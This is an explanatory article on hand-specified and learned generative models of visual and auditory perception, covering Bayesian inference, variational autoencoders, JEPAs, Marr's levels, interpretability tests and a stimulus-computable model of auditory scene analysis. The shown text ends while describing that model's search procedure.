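# Interpretability of hand-specified and learned generative models of perception

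## What is a generative model of perception, and who decides its structure?

A generative model of perception describes how things in the world produce the signals that reach the senses. For vision, it describes how objects, surfaces, light and a viewpoint produce an image. For hearing, it describes how sound sources produce the pressure wave that arrives at the ear. These causes are latent variables, quantities that the observer never measures and has to infer. Researchers can run the model forwards to simulate data, or backwards to infer the likely causes of a given image or sound. They use such models as theories of how people see and hear, and as designs for machines.

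Perception requires inference because the sensory signal is ambiguous. The luminance of a matte surface, meaning the light that reaches the eye from it, is the illumination falling on the surface multiplied by its reflectance, the share of light it reflects. The eye receives only the product. *Lighting direction and visual field modulate perceived intensity of illumination* points out that countless pairs of illumination and reflectance fit any given luminance. An observer who sees a white wall in shadow as white must therefore be relying on assumptions.

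Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, called these leaps unconscious inferences, though Ibn al-Haytham had a version of the idea some eight centuries earlier. Helmholtz held that we imagine in front of us whatever objects "would have to be there" for our nerves to be stimulated as they are. In *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) point out that this is a radical view, because it makes perceiving a kind of imagining that is checked against the senses.

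### Bayes' rule and a patch of grey

Bayes' rule turns the idea into arithmetic. Write z for a possible cause and x for the data:

p(z | x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(x)

The prior, p(z), is how probable the cause is before the data are observed. The likelihood, p(x | z), is how probable the data are if that cause is the true one. Their product, divided by p(x), gives the posterior, which is how probable the cause is given the data. p(x) is the sum of that product over every candidate cause, so the posteriors sum to one.

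In a made-up example, a patch with luminance 0.4 has only two possible interpretations. It is either a light surface in shade (reflectance 0.8, illumination 0.5), with a prior of 0.3, or a grey surface in full light (reflectance 0.4, illumination 1.0), with a prior of 0.7. Both predict a luminance of exactly 0.4, so observing that luminance leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the grey surface in full light remains more probable.

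A shadow edge is visible beside the patch with probability 0.9 if the patch lies in shade and 0.2 if it does not. When the edge is visible, the products are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which sum to 0.41. The posterior for the light surface in shade is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66, so this is now the preferred reading. Without the edge, the same calculation gives 0.03/0.59, or about 0.05.

Every number here answers a question that one can put in plain words. Someone who finds 0.66 too high can ask whether the fault lies in the prior or in the figures for the edge, and can work out what a correction would do. (With a prior of 0.1 for shade, the posterior falls to a third.)

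Real models of this type are similar but have many more variables. Murray (2020), in *A model of lightness perception guided by probabilistic assumptions*, specified a few general assumptions about local patterns of light and surface, for instance that lighting varies over a much wider range than reflectance, and that shadow boundaries tend to be straighter than the edges between differently coloured surfaces. The model searches for the best interpretation of the whole image under these assumptions. Its interpretations resemble human perception for several strong lightness illusions that earlier models failed to explain, so a short list of written assumptions can partly explain what people see.

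### Guess, render, compare

A photograph of a street could have been produced by so many combinations of objects, poses and lights that no procedure could score them all. Analysis by synthesis instead proposes some causes, renders them, compares the result with the signal, and then keeps or revises the proposal. The renderer is the part of a generative model that turns a description of causes into an image or sound.

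Yuille and Kersten (2006), in *Vision as Bayesian inference*, introduce the method with a toy world of printed letters. Their model places letters at random positions, where one can partly cover another. If the world contains only letters, its images are easy to interpret. If it also contains bars and broken pieces of letters, the same image can come from a partly covered B or from loose pieces that happen to line up. When a black bar lies across the gaps, a B behind the bar is the likelier cause, because loose pieces would have to line up by accident. When no bar is visible, a B would need an invisible white bar in front of it, so loose pieces are the likelier cause.

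Finding the best explanation requires a search. A fast edge detector first picks out strokes and groups them, and the groups suggest an E, an F or a set of parallel bars. The model of each candidate is then compared with the strokes, and the F accounts for nearly all of them. Yuille and Kersten also describe a system that does this with photographs. In one photograph, a fast detector marks a face in the bark of a tree, but the system rejects the face because a generative model of tree bark explains those pixels better. The system searches by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through possible descriptions of the scene. The number of regions is a latent variable, so a step can add or remove a region as well as alter one. The system accepts or rejects each step according to how well the new description explains the image.

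Yuille and Kersten add that Bayesian inference does not strictly need analysis by synthesis. When the early cues are strong enough, the system can accept a proposal without checking it. The generative model specifies which causes are probable and what they would look like, and the inference algorithm finds good ones. One can replace the algorithm without changing the model.

### Going straight to the label

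The face detector in that system, taken by itself, performs discriminative inference. It maps pixels to a label, "face" or "no face", without modeling how a face produces those pixels. In the statistical sense that Peters and colleagues start from, a discriminative model represents only p(z | x), the probability of the causes given the data. A generative model represents the joint probability of causes and data, from which one can simulate new data and, with some extra work, derive p(z | x).

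There are good arguments for the direct route. People can classify a picture in 150 to 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time for repeated rendering and comparing, and discriminative networks have predicted the activity of neurons in the primate visual system better than rival models. In the Simons Foundation's *Reaching Across the Aisle to Find the Algorithms of Vision* (2021), the MIT neuroscientist Jim DiCarlo pointed out that experimenters can only judge a model that takes real images as input. At the time, few generative models of vision could do so beyond toy problems. Image generators have since become large and very capable, but their latent variables still don't have names.

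The argument for a generative model is that it keeps separate the things that change separately. When someone walks from a street into a room, the light changes, but the physics that turns light and surfaces into an image stays the same. In the example of the grey patch, moving to a shadier place might raise the prior for shade from 0.3 to 0.5. Only the prior has to change, and the posterior after seeing an edge rises to 0.45/0.55, about 0.82. A network that had learned to output 0.66 for "edge present" would keep doing so until someone retrained it or corrected its output.

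The distinction between generative and discriminative models is not always clear. Peters and colleagues compare two linear regression models with identical weights. The first looks like a discriminative mapping from images to causes, while the second comes with the information that its weights compute the posterior of some generative model. Inspecting the weights could not distinguish the two. Whether such a system counts as generative depends on whether the word refers to its purpose, the information in it or the mechanism it uses, and people who argue about the word often mean different things by it.

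A mapping of the second type performs amortized inference. A network learns to guess the causes directly from the data, so it needs no long search for each new input. For the patch, this would be a table with two entries, 0.66 for an edge and 0.05 for none. Peters and colleagues think the primate brain may do something similar, making a quick guess first and then refining it more slowly when the scene is new, half hidden or important.

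### The same patch in a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learn together to reproduce images. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, or strictly into a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder turns a list drawn from that range back into an image. It is a generative model in the full sense, with a prior over the lists (usually a standard bell curve for each number) and a decoder that serves as renderer. The encoder performs the amortized inference. Training raises a lower bound on the log probability of the images:

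log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's output. The first term on the right is high when lists drawn from q decode to something close to the original image. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior.

When a trained autoencoder receives an image with the patch and its shadow edge, the encoder returns thirty-two numbers, such as 0.7, −1.2 and 0.1, and the decoder turns them into an image in which the patch has a luminance near 0.4. None of the numbers is labelled as reflectance, and training did not require any of them to represent it, so they don't directly show whether the surface is light or grey. They only have to encode the luminance of 0.4, because a light surface in shadow and a grey surface in brighter light produce the same pixels. Over many images, the network may well learn to encode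 lighting separately from surfaces, since one lamp affects many patches at once and can be represented more compactly that way, but researchers would have to establish this by experiment.

Even the axes are arbitrary. If we rotate every list of numbers and have the decoder undo the rotation, the model assigns each image the same probability as before, because the bell-shaped prior is the same in every direction.

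In *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding*, Williams (2023) notes that when one vector represents a whole bedroom, it is hard to change only the colour of the bedspread. Williams argues for models with separate variables for each object's shape, texture and pose, and for the camera and lighting. Such a model is readable and editable by design, but inference is computationally demanding and the model cannot represent what its author left out.

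### Four parts, written or learned

The grey patch and the autoencoder differ in more than one respect. Either a person or training can supply each of a model's four parts: the variables, the structure that links them, the numerical parameters, and the inference algorithm. The table sorts the models discussed so far, along with two that Williams describes.

| Model | Variables | Structure | Numerical parameters | Inference algorithm |
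|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | Written: reflectance, illumination | Written: luminance is their product | Written | Written: compare both readings |
| Image parsing | Written: number, type, region and shape of patterns | Written: a two-level grammar of scenes | Learned from labelled examples for faces and text | Written search, with learned detectors proposing |
| Blanz and Vetter's face model | Shape, texture and viewing conditions written as groups; dimensions of shape and texture learned | Written: linear face model, camera, shading formula | Learned from laser scans of faces | Written: adjust the variables until the error is small |
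| CodeNeRF | Shape and texture written as groups; contents learned | Rendering formula written; object network learned | Learned | Written: adjust the codes until the error is small |
| Variational autoencoder | Length of the list written; contents learned | Learned, within an architecture that someone chose | Learned | Learned encoder |

The models in the middle rows are instructive because they combine hand-specified and learned parts. Blanz and Vetter's 1999 model starts from laser scans of 200 people, with about 70,000 points on each face. A statistical procedure finds the main ways in which shape and colour vary, treating the two separately, and hand-written equations for the camera and shading turn the resulting face into an image. CodeNeRF, from 2021, gives each object in a class, such as cars, one code for shape and one for texture. A neural network takes both codes and a point in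 space and returns the colour and density at that point, and a fixed formula adds these up along each line of sight. Because the designers kept the two codes separate, a user can put one car's texture on another car's shape. However, the individual numbers in the texture code have no assigned meanings, just like those in the autoencoder.

"Hand-specified" and "learned" are the ends of a range. In a hand-specified model, a person wrote down the variables and structure, even if some of the numbers came from data. The auditory scene model of Cusimano and colleagues, with its named sound sources, is near that end. A learned model gets its variables and structure from training. Hardly any working system is purely one or the other. Somebody chose the length of the autoencoder's list, and even the most carefully written models usually have numbers fitted to data.

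Writing a variable down fixes what it means in the model but does not show that a brain uses it, so a readable model can still be a wrong theory. Peters and colleagues imagine a graphics program that renders a bear from three settings: whether it is real or a toy, its size, and its distance. Another program could produce exactly the same images from the position of each point on the bear's surface. An observer who had seen only the images might represent the variables of either program, or of neither. Howe and colleagues, cited by Yuille and Kersten, raise a more radical doubt. They question whether vision estimates physical quantities at all and suggest that it may rank stimuli by past experience of similar ones.

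### Networks that fill in missing video

Many learned models of vision now train by predicting hidden parts of a video, which sounds like a generative task. Some output the missing pixels. Those that also define a probability distribution over those pixels are generative models in the strict sense, even if their internal variables are hard to interpret.

Others, such as the model described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), never render anything. Its encoder has up to a billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of video. The model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. One encoder turns the visible part of the input into a list of numbers, another does the same for the hidden part, and a predictor tries to predict the second list from the first. The error is the distance between the predicted list and the actual one. Such a network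 assigns no probability to a video frame and cannot produce one.

Researchers disagree about how much that matters. In *Var-JEPA*, Gögl and Yau (2026) call the separation from generative modelling "largely rhetorical rather than structural". They argue that the predictor acts as a prior over the representation of the hidden part, given that of the visible part, and that a JEPA is roughly two coupled variational autoencoders with every distribution shrunk to a point and the decoders removed. The argument is persuasive about the predictor but less so about the whole, since their own model has to restore the decoders. Without decoders, an encoder that returns the same list for every input scores perfectly, so builders of JEPAs have to add other devices to prevent this.

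In *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) gave a JEPA a random latent variable, with a learned prior and posterior, but no decoder. If the visible part of a scene shows pavement, a parked car and open sky, the hidden region could contain a hydrant or a pedestrian. Their model can represent that range of possibilities, whereas an ordinary JEPA makes a single prediction. It is a probabilistic latent-variable model, but its probabilities are over representations, not images, and they describe it as "non-generative by design". That seems right in the strict sense of "generative", which requires a route from causes to sensory data.

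An encoder may still contain information beyond what its training objective specifies. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) uses a score that measures how strongly a JEPA encoder's output responds to small changes in the image. Balestriero and colleagues found in 2025 that this score tends to be higher for images from densely populated regions of the data. The encoder has therefore learned something about which images are common without using a renderer, but this falls well short of explaining which objects and light produced a given image.

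The numbers in a JEPA's representation also have no predefined meanings. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that if a JEPA predicts perfectly, it will still do so after any invertible linear transformation of its representation, provided the predictor is adjusted to match. The autoencoder's prior narrows that freedom to rotations and reflections. Two JEPAs trained separately could therefore represent the same scene with quite different numbers, and only experiments on the trained network can show whether those numbers encode a quantity such as velocity.

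## What does it mean to interpret such a model, and how is it measured?

In this field, "explanation" can mean explaining why a model gave a particular output or using a model to explain how people perceive. In the grey patch example, the model's output was a light surface in shade because a shadow edge was visible, and such an edge is 4.5 times as probable beside a shaded patch as beside an unshaded one. The arithmetic is enough to explain that output. An explanation of human perception would claim that people see the patch as light because their visual systems rely on similar assumptions about shadows. That claim could be false even if the arithmetic is correct, so testing it requires experiments on people.

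Conversely, a network could predict people's judgements closely while nobody could tell how it arrives at them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that "explanation" in machine learning normally refers to how a model works, not how the world works. A perception scientist usually wants to know how the world works, or at least how human perception does.

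### Marr's levels

The standard framework for explaining perception comes from David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), he complained that studying neurons and measuring people's perceptual abilities only described behaviour, without explaining it. Researchers had found cells that respond to the sight of a hand. Marr argued that if they had really understood how such a cell works, they could have programmed a computer to detect hands, and they couldn't. Even finding a cell that fired only at the sight of one's grandmother would show that such cells exist, but not why the brain needs one or how it could build one. The same complaint applies to finding a unit in a trained network that responds to shadows.

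Marr proposed explaining a system at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and procedure, and the implementation level covers its physical hardware. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, retell Marr's example of a cash register. The order in which a cashier rings up items does not change the total, and the rules of arithmetic explain why, whether the machine uses gears or chips.

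For the grey patch, the problem is to recover reflectance and illumination from their product, given which reflectances and illuminations are common in the world. One algorithm compares both interpretations each time, and another looks up a stored answer. Either could run on neurons or silicon. Ku and colleagues place Bayesian models of perception at the computational level. They note that these models are useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the system's departures from the ideal are clues to its procedure. A model like Murray's can therefore explain a lightness illusion even if the model's search procedure resembles nothing in the brain.

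The levels are not completely separate. In the book's closing chapter, Marr (1982), in *Vision*, compared a formula for filtering an image with a piece of retina that probably computes something close to it, and with a silicon chip that does the same. All three share a function. Marr thought that the theory of what to compute depends only on the task, whereas the algorithm depends both on that theory and on the hardware. (An earlier working paper, Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four levels, with one for the choice of mechanism and another for its physical realisation.)

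With a hand-specified model, the author writes down the computational level. With a learned model, people write the training objective, and Ku and colleagues suggest starting there because it is the part we understand. Their example is a language model, which learns to predict the next word or word fragment. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. One can predict this kind of error from the objective without looking inside the network.

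This approach helps less with perception because the objective often does not refer to the causes of the signal, as with the autoencoder. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues more generally that Marr's levels apply only trivially to a trained network until someone has interpreted its states. Calling its vectors the representation and its chain of calculations the algorithm does not explain what the vectors represent.

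The choice of level also affects whether two networks count as doing the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined networks that had learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour clock gives 2. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether such networks shared a solution. Their circuits differed, but they did share a solution at a more abstract level. Two networks that judge lightness equally well might likewise compute the same thing with entirely different circuits.

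### Transparency and explanations added afterwards

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what that meant. Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which people add after the model is built.

Lipton distinguishes three forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if we understand its learning procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will converge on a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same three terms but applies algorithmic transparency to the process from input to output. The difference matters for models of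 perception, which may have both a training procedure and an inference algorithm, because we may understand one much better than the other.

The grey patch model is simulatable, because a person can quickly work through it by hand. Nobody could do this for the random walk in the previous section's image-parsing system, but much of that system is decomposable, because each step changes the scene description in a way that can be put into words. The variational autoencoder is neither simulatable nor decomposable, and its learning procedure does not guarantee a unique solution, because its axes are arbitrary.

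A simple mathematical form does not guarantee that a model is interpretable. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough inputs is harder to grasp than a compact neural network, and that its weights can mislead. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, and lists of similar examples. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image that would most affect the output if they changed. These methods work on opaque models without reducing their accuracy. Lipton remarks that people are interpretable only in this sense, because we may reach a decision by one process and explain it by another. For the same reason, a system tuned to give satisfying explanations may give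 plausible but false ones.

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions we should build models that are interpretable from the start. She reasons that an added explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equal to the original model and we could throw the original away. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user may not know when. An explanation can also leave out important information. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog that look almost the same, although one gives the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

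An explanation can match a model's outputs and still name the wrong cause. ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Explanations of perception models could easily go wrong in the same way. One might say that a network labels a surface white because it has estimated the lighting. This explanation might predict the network's answers well even if the network only compares the surface with its surroundings.

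Rudin's alternative seems to work well when the inputs are already meaningful. In data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Pixels are not meaningful in the way that age is. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define in computer vision, where deep learning brought large gains, though some forms of it can be built in without losing accuracy.

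Hand-specified generative models are the obvious candidates for models of this kind in perception. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that most of applied Bayesian statistics arguably counts as interpretable, because its models have to follow an interpretable generative process. A generative process alone is not enough, since the autoencoder also has one but its variables have no names.

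The argument about faithfulness also seems weaker in science than in a courtroom. Physicists who ignore air resistance know roughly how large their error will be. A partial account of a network can be useful in the same way, provided someone measures where it fails.

### Four tests

A model of a changing scene contains a state, meaning the values of its latent variables at one moment, and rules for how one state leads to the next. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* that one can be readable without the other. In some models, the state is a vector and the rules are the weights of a network, so both are hard to read. In others, the state consists of symbols but a network computes the transitions, so we can read what situation the model has inferred but not why it predicts a particular change. Both are symbolic in the Apperception Engine,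 a program that builds a logical theory to account for a sequence of sensor readings. One of its rules might be that anything on will be off at the next step. Evans and colleagues admit that learned programs become less readable when they are large, but still prefer them to a large array of numbers.

Two more questions arise for perception, because the model also has to get from the signal to the state, and because people may want to use the state to control the output. That gives four tests:

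1. Readable state: can a person tell what the inferred variables stand for, for instance that one number is the reflectance of a wall?
2. Readable rules: can a person read what links the variables to one another, to later states and to the signal, as in "luminance is illumination times reflectance"?
3. Followable inference: can a person follow how the system got from this signal to this state, and why it rejected the alternatives?
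4. Editable state: if someone changes a variable, does the output change as it would if the world had changed in that way?

The grey patch passes all four. Image parsing has a readable state, but we can follow only part of its inference, because a learned detector proposes the faces and we cannot easily tell why it picked a particular spot. In the autoencoder, we can change a number and decode the result, but we cannot say what the result should be without knowing what the number stands for.

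For a network without named variables, reading the state is itself an experiment. Researchers usually train a probe, a small model that tries to read a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the quantity is decodable. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, built a definition on this idea. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the data that a camera or other sensor records, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the data into internal activity. Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the world, such as the velocity of a ball. The activity contains a world model if there is a simple function g, often a linear one, for which

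g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

holds to a good approximation. The function g is the probe. It has to be simple because a powerful probe could work out the velocity by itself, and its success would then tell us little about the network.

Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute the same quantity directly from the data. Suppose the input lists a ball's position in two successive frames. Velocity is proportional to the difference between the positions, so a linear probe would find it in the raw input, and finding it inside the network would not show that the network had learned it. The input can also contain a system's state in less obvious ways. Floris Takens proved that if n numbers describe the state, then 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity will generally contain a distorted copy of the whole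 state. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed, so five readings are enough.

A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function can read the quantity from the output. A network trained to report velocity therefore doesn't have an emergent model of velocity, because its output already gives the velocity. A world model is "causal" if the quantity determines some aspect of the output. A probe alone cannot establish this, because it may pick up information that the rest of the network ignores. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and had a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote negative text when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. A world model is "local" if it works only for some inputs, and Li and colleagues suspect that this is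 the most we can hope for in general-purpose systems.

The definition makes the readable-state test precise and partly covers the editing test, but being causal is a weaker requirement than being editable. If raising a ball's decoded velocity reliably turned the ball red, velocity would be causal in this sense, but the output would not have changed the way the world would if the ball sped up. The definition also leaves out the rules, because Li and colleagues deliberately restrict it to states and do not require the network to simulate what happens next.

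### Sliders and target images

A probe can find a variable that no person would recognise from its effects. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, therefore tested interpretability with human participants. Participants saw an image and a target, both generated by the same model, and used controls, one for each of the model's latent variables, to change the image until it matched the target. Ross and colleagues reasoned that people would do this faster and more reliably if they understood what the controls meant.

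The study used three datasets. dSprites contains small black-and-white images of a shape that varies in type, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Sinelines contains curves made by adding a straight line to a wave, and they vary in slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. For both datasets, a "ground-truth" model with exactly these variables as its controls was compared with a plain autoencoder, which has no prior over its codes, and a variational autoencoder, each with a five-number code. The third dataset, MNIST, contains handwritten digits, whose true variables are unknown. The models for MNIST included InfoGAN and β-TCVAE, which are both meant to make each number in the code control one thing, and a semi-supervised version of β-TCVAE with a separate control for which digit to draw.

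Fifteen people recruited online did the task for each condition. A target counted as solved at 90% agreement (75% for digits), and people could skip it after 30 or 45 seconds. The disentanglement score in the table measures how closely each latent variable corresponds to one true variable, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Model (five latent variables) | Disentanglement score | Targets solved | Difficulty rating (1–7) |
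|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Digits | Autoencoder | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| Digits | Variational autoencoder | – | 40% | 5.9 |
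| Digits | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| Digits | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | – | 73% | 3.4 |

The models differed in whether people could give each control a meaning. In smaller sessions where participants thought aloud, one person named all five dSprites controls of the ground-truth model on the first question. With the plain autoencoder, people gave up looking for meanings and nudged one slider after another while watching the agreement score. One participant found this so mindless that they could have held a conversation while doing it. For the semi-supervised digit model, people independently gave several controls similar labels, such as "rotate" and "thickness".

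The results for the ground-truth models are solid, but those for digits are slightly weaker. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, which calls for a strict significance threshold. The difference between the autoencoder and the semi-supervised model meets that threshold for error over time but not for targets solved (p = 0.0006). The semi-supervised model's designers also explicitly trained one variable to represent the digit, and every participant who thought aloud mentioned being able to choose the number. Part of the model's advantage therefore comes from a variable whose meaning people had specified.

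How interpretable a model appears depends on the test. Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler one, in which people saw one image and judged whether a hidden variable was low, medium or high by comparing the image with examples. This test failed to distinguish the models. On Sinelines, people who were given sorted examples scored 81% with the autoencoder and 65% with the ground truth. They were matching pictures without trying to understand the variables, and some meaningful variables were hard to judge that way. For example, a rotation close to zero looks the same as one close to a full turn.

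The reconstruction task tests whether people understand the state and, to some extent, the link from state to image. It does not test whether they can follow the inference, since participants never saw the encoder run. The task is also limited to a handful of variables. Ross and colleagues suspect that a hundred variables would overwhelm anyone unless only a few mattered at once.

Recent image generators have the same problem on a larger scale. In the user study of *LatentGandr* (2026), an interface for exploring such a generator, participants found it somewhat unclear which features each slider controlled, especially when one slider changed several things, and some asked for labels. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) recovers the visual expectations of multimodal language models as a probability distribution over a generator's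 settings. Unless those settings have names, researchers cannot tell from the distribution what the expectations are. Earlier experiments used directions found by a statistical procedure, and many of these mixed several features. The newer work uses a tool that finds named directions automatically. Names assigned after training are still post-hoc explanations, so someone has to check that the slider labelled "age" changes age and little else.

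### Seeing the formula, missing the mistake

Understanding a model should help people notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw a model with two inputs and others one with eight. Some saw the formula and others only its predictions, which were almost always the same in every condition. The simplest version was:

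price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw this formula guessed the model's predictions more accurately than the other groups did (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). But they did not follow those predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box (p = 0.5), although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

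One apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000, which is far too high because it counts every bathroom at full value. Surprisingly, people who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result.

Seeing the formula did not always make people worse at correcting the model. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and those shown a formula did no worse. In the fourth, people who saw the formula again did worse if they had not been warned that the apartment was unusual (p < 0.001), but there was no significant difference among those who had. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload is the cause, because people busy with coefficients overlook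 the unusual apartment. This explanation fits the fourth experiment well.

It is unclear how much of this applies to models of perception. The participants were laypeople using one regression model with meaningful inputs, whereas the people who interpret perception models are typically researchers. A parsed street scene can have far more latent variables than an apartment has features, which could make overload worse. But a renderer can turn those variables back into a picture, and if the model has wrongly inferred a face in the bark of a tree, almost anyone can see the mistake. Anyone who calls a perception model interpretable still needs to specify the user and the task, because a person can predict a model's output well and still miss its errors.

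Transparency also clearly helped in one part of the experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed apartments whose prices the model would get badly wrong. They read the model's coefficients and used the one for bathrooms, $350,000 each, to find such apartments. They note that this kind of debugging would have been harder with a black box.

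## What can be read from a model written by hand?

Anyone who reads the apartment formula can see that it overvalues bathrooms. *Listening with generative models* (Cusimano, Hewitt and McDermott, 2024) shows how much can be learned by reading a model of perception in the same way, when its input is a raw recording and its variables describe a whole scene.

Their model is a theory of auditory scene analysis, the ability to tell which parts of a sound come from which source. When a kettle, a bird and a passing car sound together, the ear receives only the sum of their pressure waves. Countless combinations of sources would produce the same sum, just as countless pairs of illumination and reflectance fit one luminance. Most earlier Bayesian models of this ability took a written list of tones as input, so researchers could not test them on recordings. The newer model is stimulus-computable, meaning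 it takes the sound itself as input, whether a laboratory illusion or a recording of someone brushing their teeth.

### Sources and events

The model describes a scene as a set of sources, each of which emits a series of events. A source can be a noise (surf, shaken coins), a harmonic sound (vowels, a bee's buzz) or a whistle (kettles, many birds). An event is a period when the source is active, such as a single chirp. It has an onset, an offset and an amplitude that can rise and fall. Harmonic and whistle events also have a fundamental frequency, which people hear as pitch. Noise and harmonic sources have a spectrum, which describes how their energy varies with frequency. The spectrum is the same for every event from one source.

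The priors have two levels. The model gives each source its own average duration and spread, and draws the durations of its events from a distribution with those settings. This accommodates both hammer blows, which are short and alike, and the notes of a white-throated sparrow, which are longer and more varied. A higher-level prior specifies which settings are common among sources. Amplitude, pitch and spectrum work similarly, except that each is a curve. Their prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, with settings for how far and how quickly a curve tends to vary from its average. For example, a trombone's pitch moves slowly over a wide range, while the pitch of a spring peeper, a small frog, moves quickly over a narrow one.

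Written out, the prior probability of a scene S is

p(S) = p(n) × ∏ p(Tᵢ) p(mᵢ) p(Θᵢ | Tᵢ) p(Eᵢ | Θᵢ, mᵢ)

where n is the number of sources and the product runs over them. For source i, Tᵢ is its type, mᵢ its number of events, Θᵢ its settings and Eᵢ the events themselves. Each factor has a meaning that one can state and dispute. The three types are equally probable, for example, the expected number of sources is one per second of sound, and each further event from a source halves the probability.

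People wrote all the model's variables and its structure, but some of its numbers came from data. Cusimano and colleagues used recordings of speech, instruments, birdsong and textures such as running water to fit the priors on how curves vary. About a minute of audio was enough for each set of priors because each prior had only two or three numbers to fit.

### Scoring a scene against a sound

The renderer makes a whistle from one pure tone, a harmonic sound from up to 200 tones at whole multiples of the fundamental, and a noise from filtered random samples. It then adds the sources together.

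To compare the result with a recording, the model converts both into cochleagrams. A cochleagram is a picture of a sound, with time on one axis and frequency on the other, that approximates how the ear filters it. This one has 64 frequency channels and a new column every 10 milliseconds. The likelihood treats the recording as a noisy copy of the rendered scene:

log p(X | S) = constant − Σ (observed − rendered)² / (2 × 10²)

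The sum runs over all cells of the picture. The 10 is the assumed noise level in decibels, which the researchers set by hand. A cell that is 10 decibels off adds a penalty of 0.5, and one that is 20 decibels off adds 2, so large errors count disproportionately more than small ones. Comparing cochleagrams instead of waveforms makes sense for a theory of hearing, because people cannot detect differences that the ear's filtering removes.

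### How the search works

The model needs an inference algorithm to find good scenes, and Cusimano and colleagues based theirs on analysis by synthesis. If a recording contains several pure tones that start together, they could be several whistles or the components of one harmonic sound.

First, a neural network proposes events, a step called amortized inference. Cusimano and colleagues adapted a network that finds objects in photographs so that it marks regions of a cochleagram and estimates each event's type, timing, amplitude and pitch. They trained it on 100,000 sounds sampled from the generative model, so they knew exactly what caused each one. The network makes mistakes, and it may well propose both the whistles and the harmonic sound.

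The algorithm then moves through the recording from start to finish, grouping the proposed events into sources. It can add an event to an existing source, start a new source with it or leave it out. The number of possible scenes soon becomes unmanageable, so the researchers added rules of thumb, such as considering at most five candidate events in one round and at most four sources in a scene.

Next, the algorithm optimizes each candidate scene by adjusting the onsets, pitches, amplitudes and source settings in small steps that raise a bound on the scene's probability. It takes up to 2,000 steps for an everyday sound and 4,000 for an illusion. The renderer had to be differentiable so that the algorithm can calculate how a small change in any variable would alter the sound. The optimization produces a range of values for each variable instead of a single best guess.

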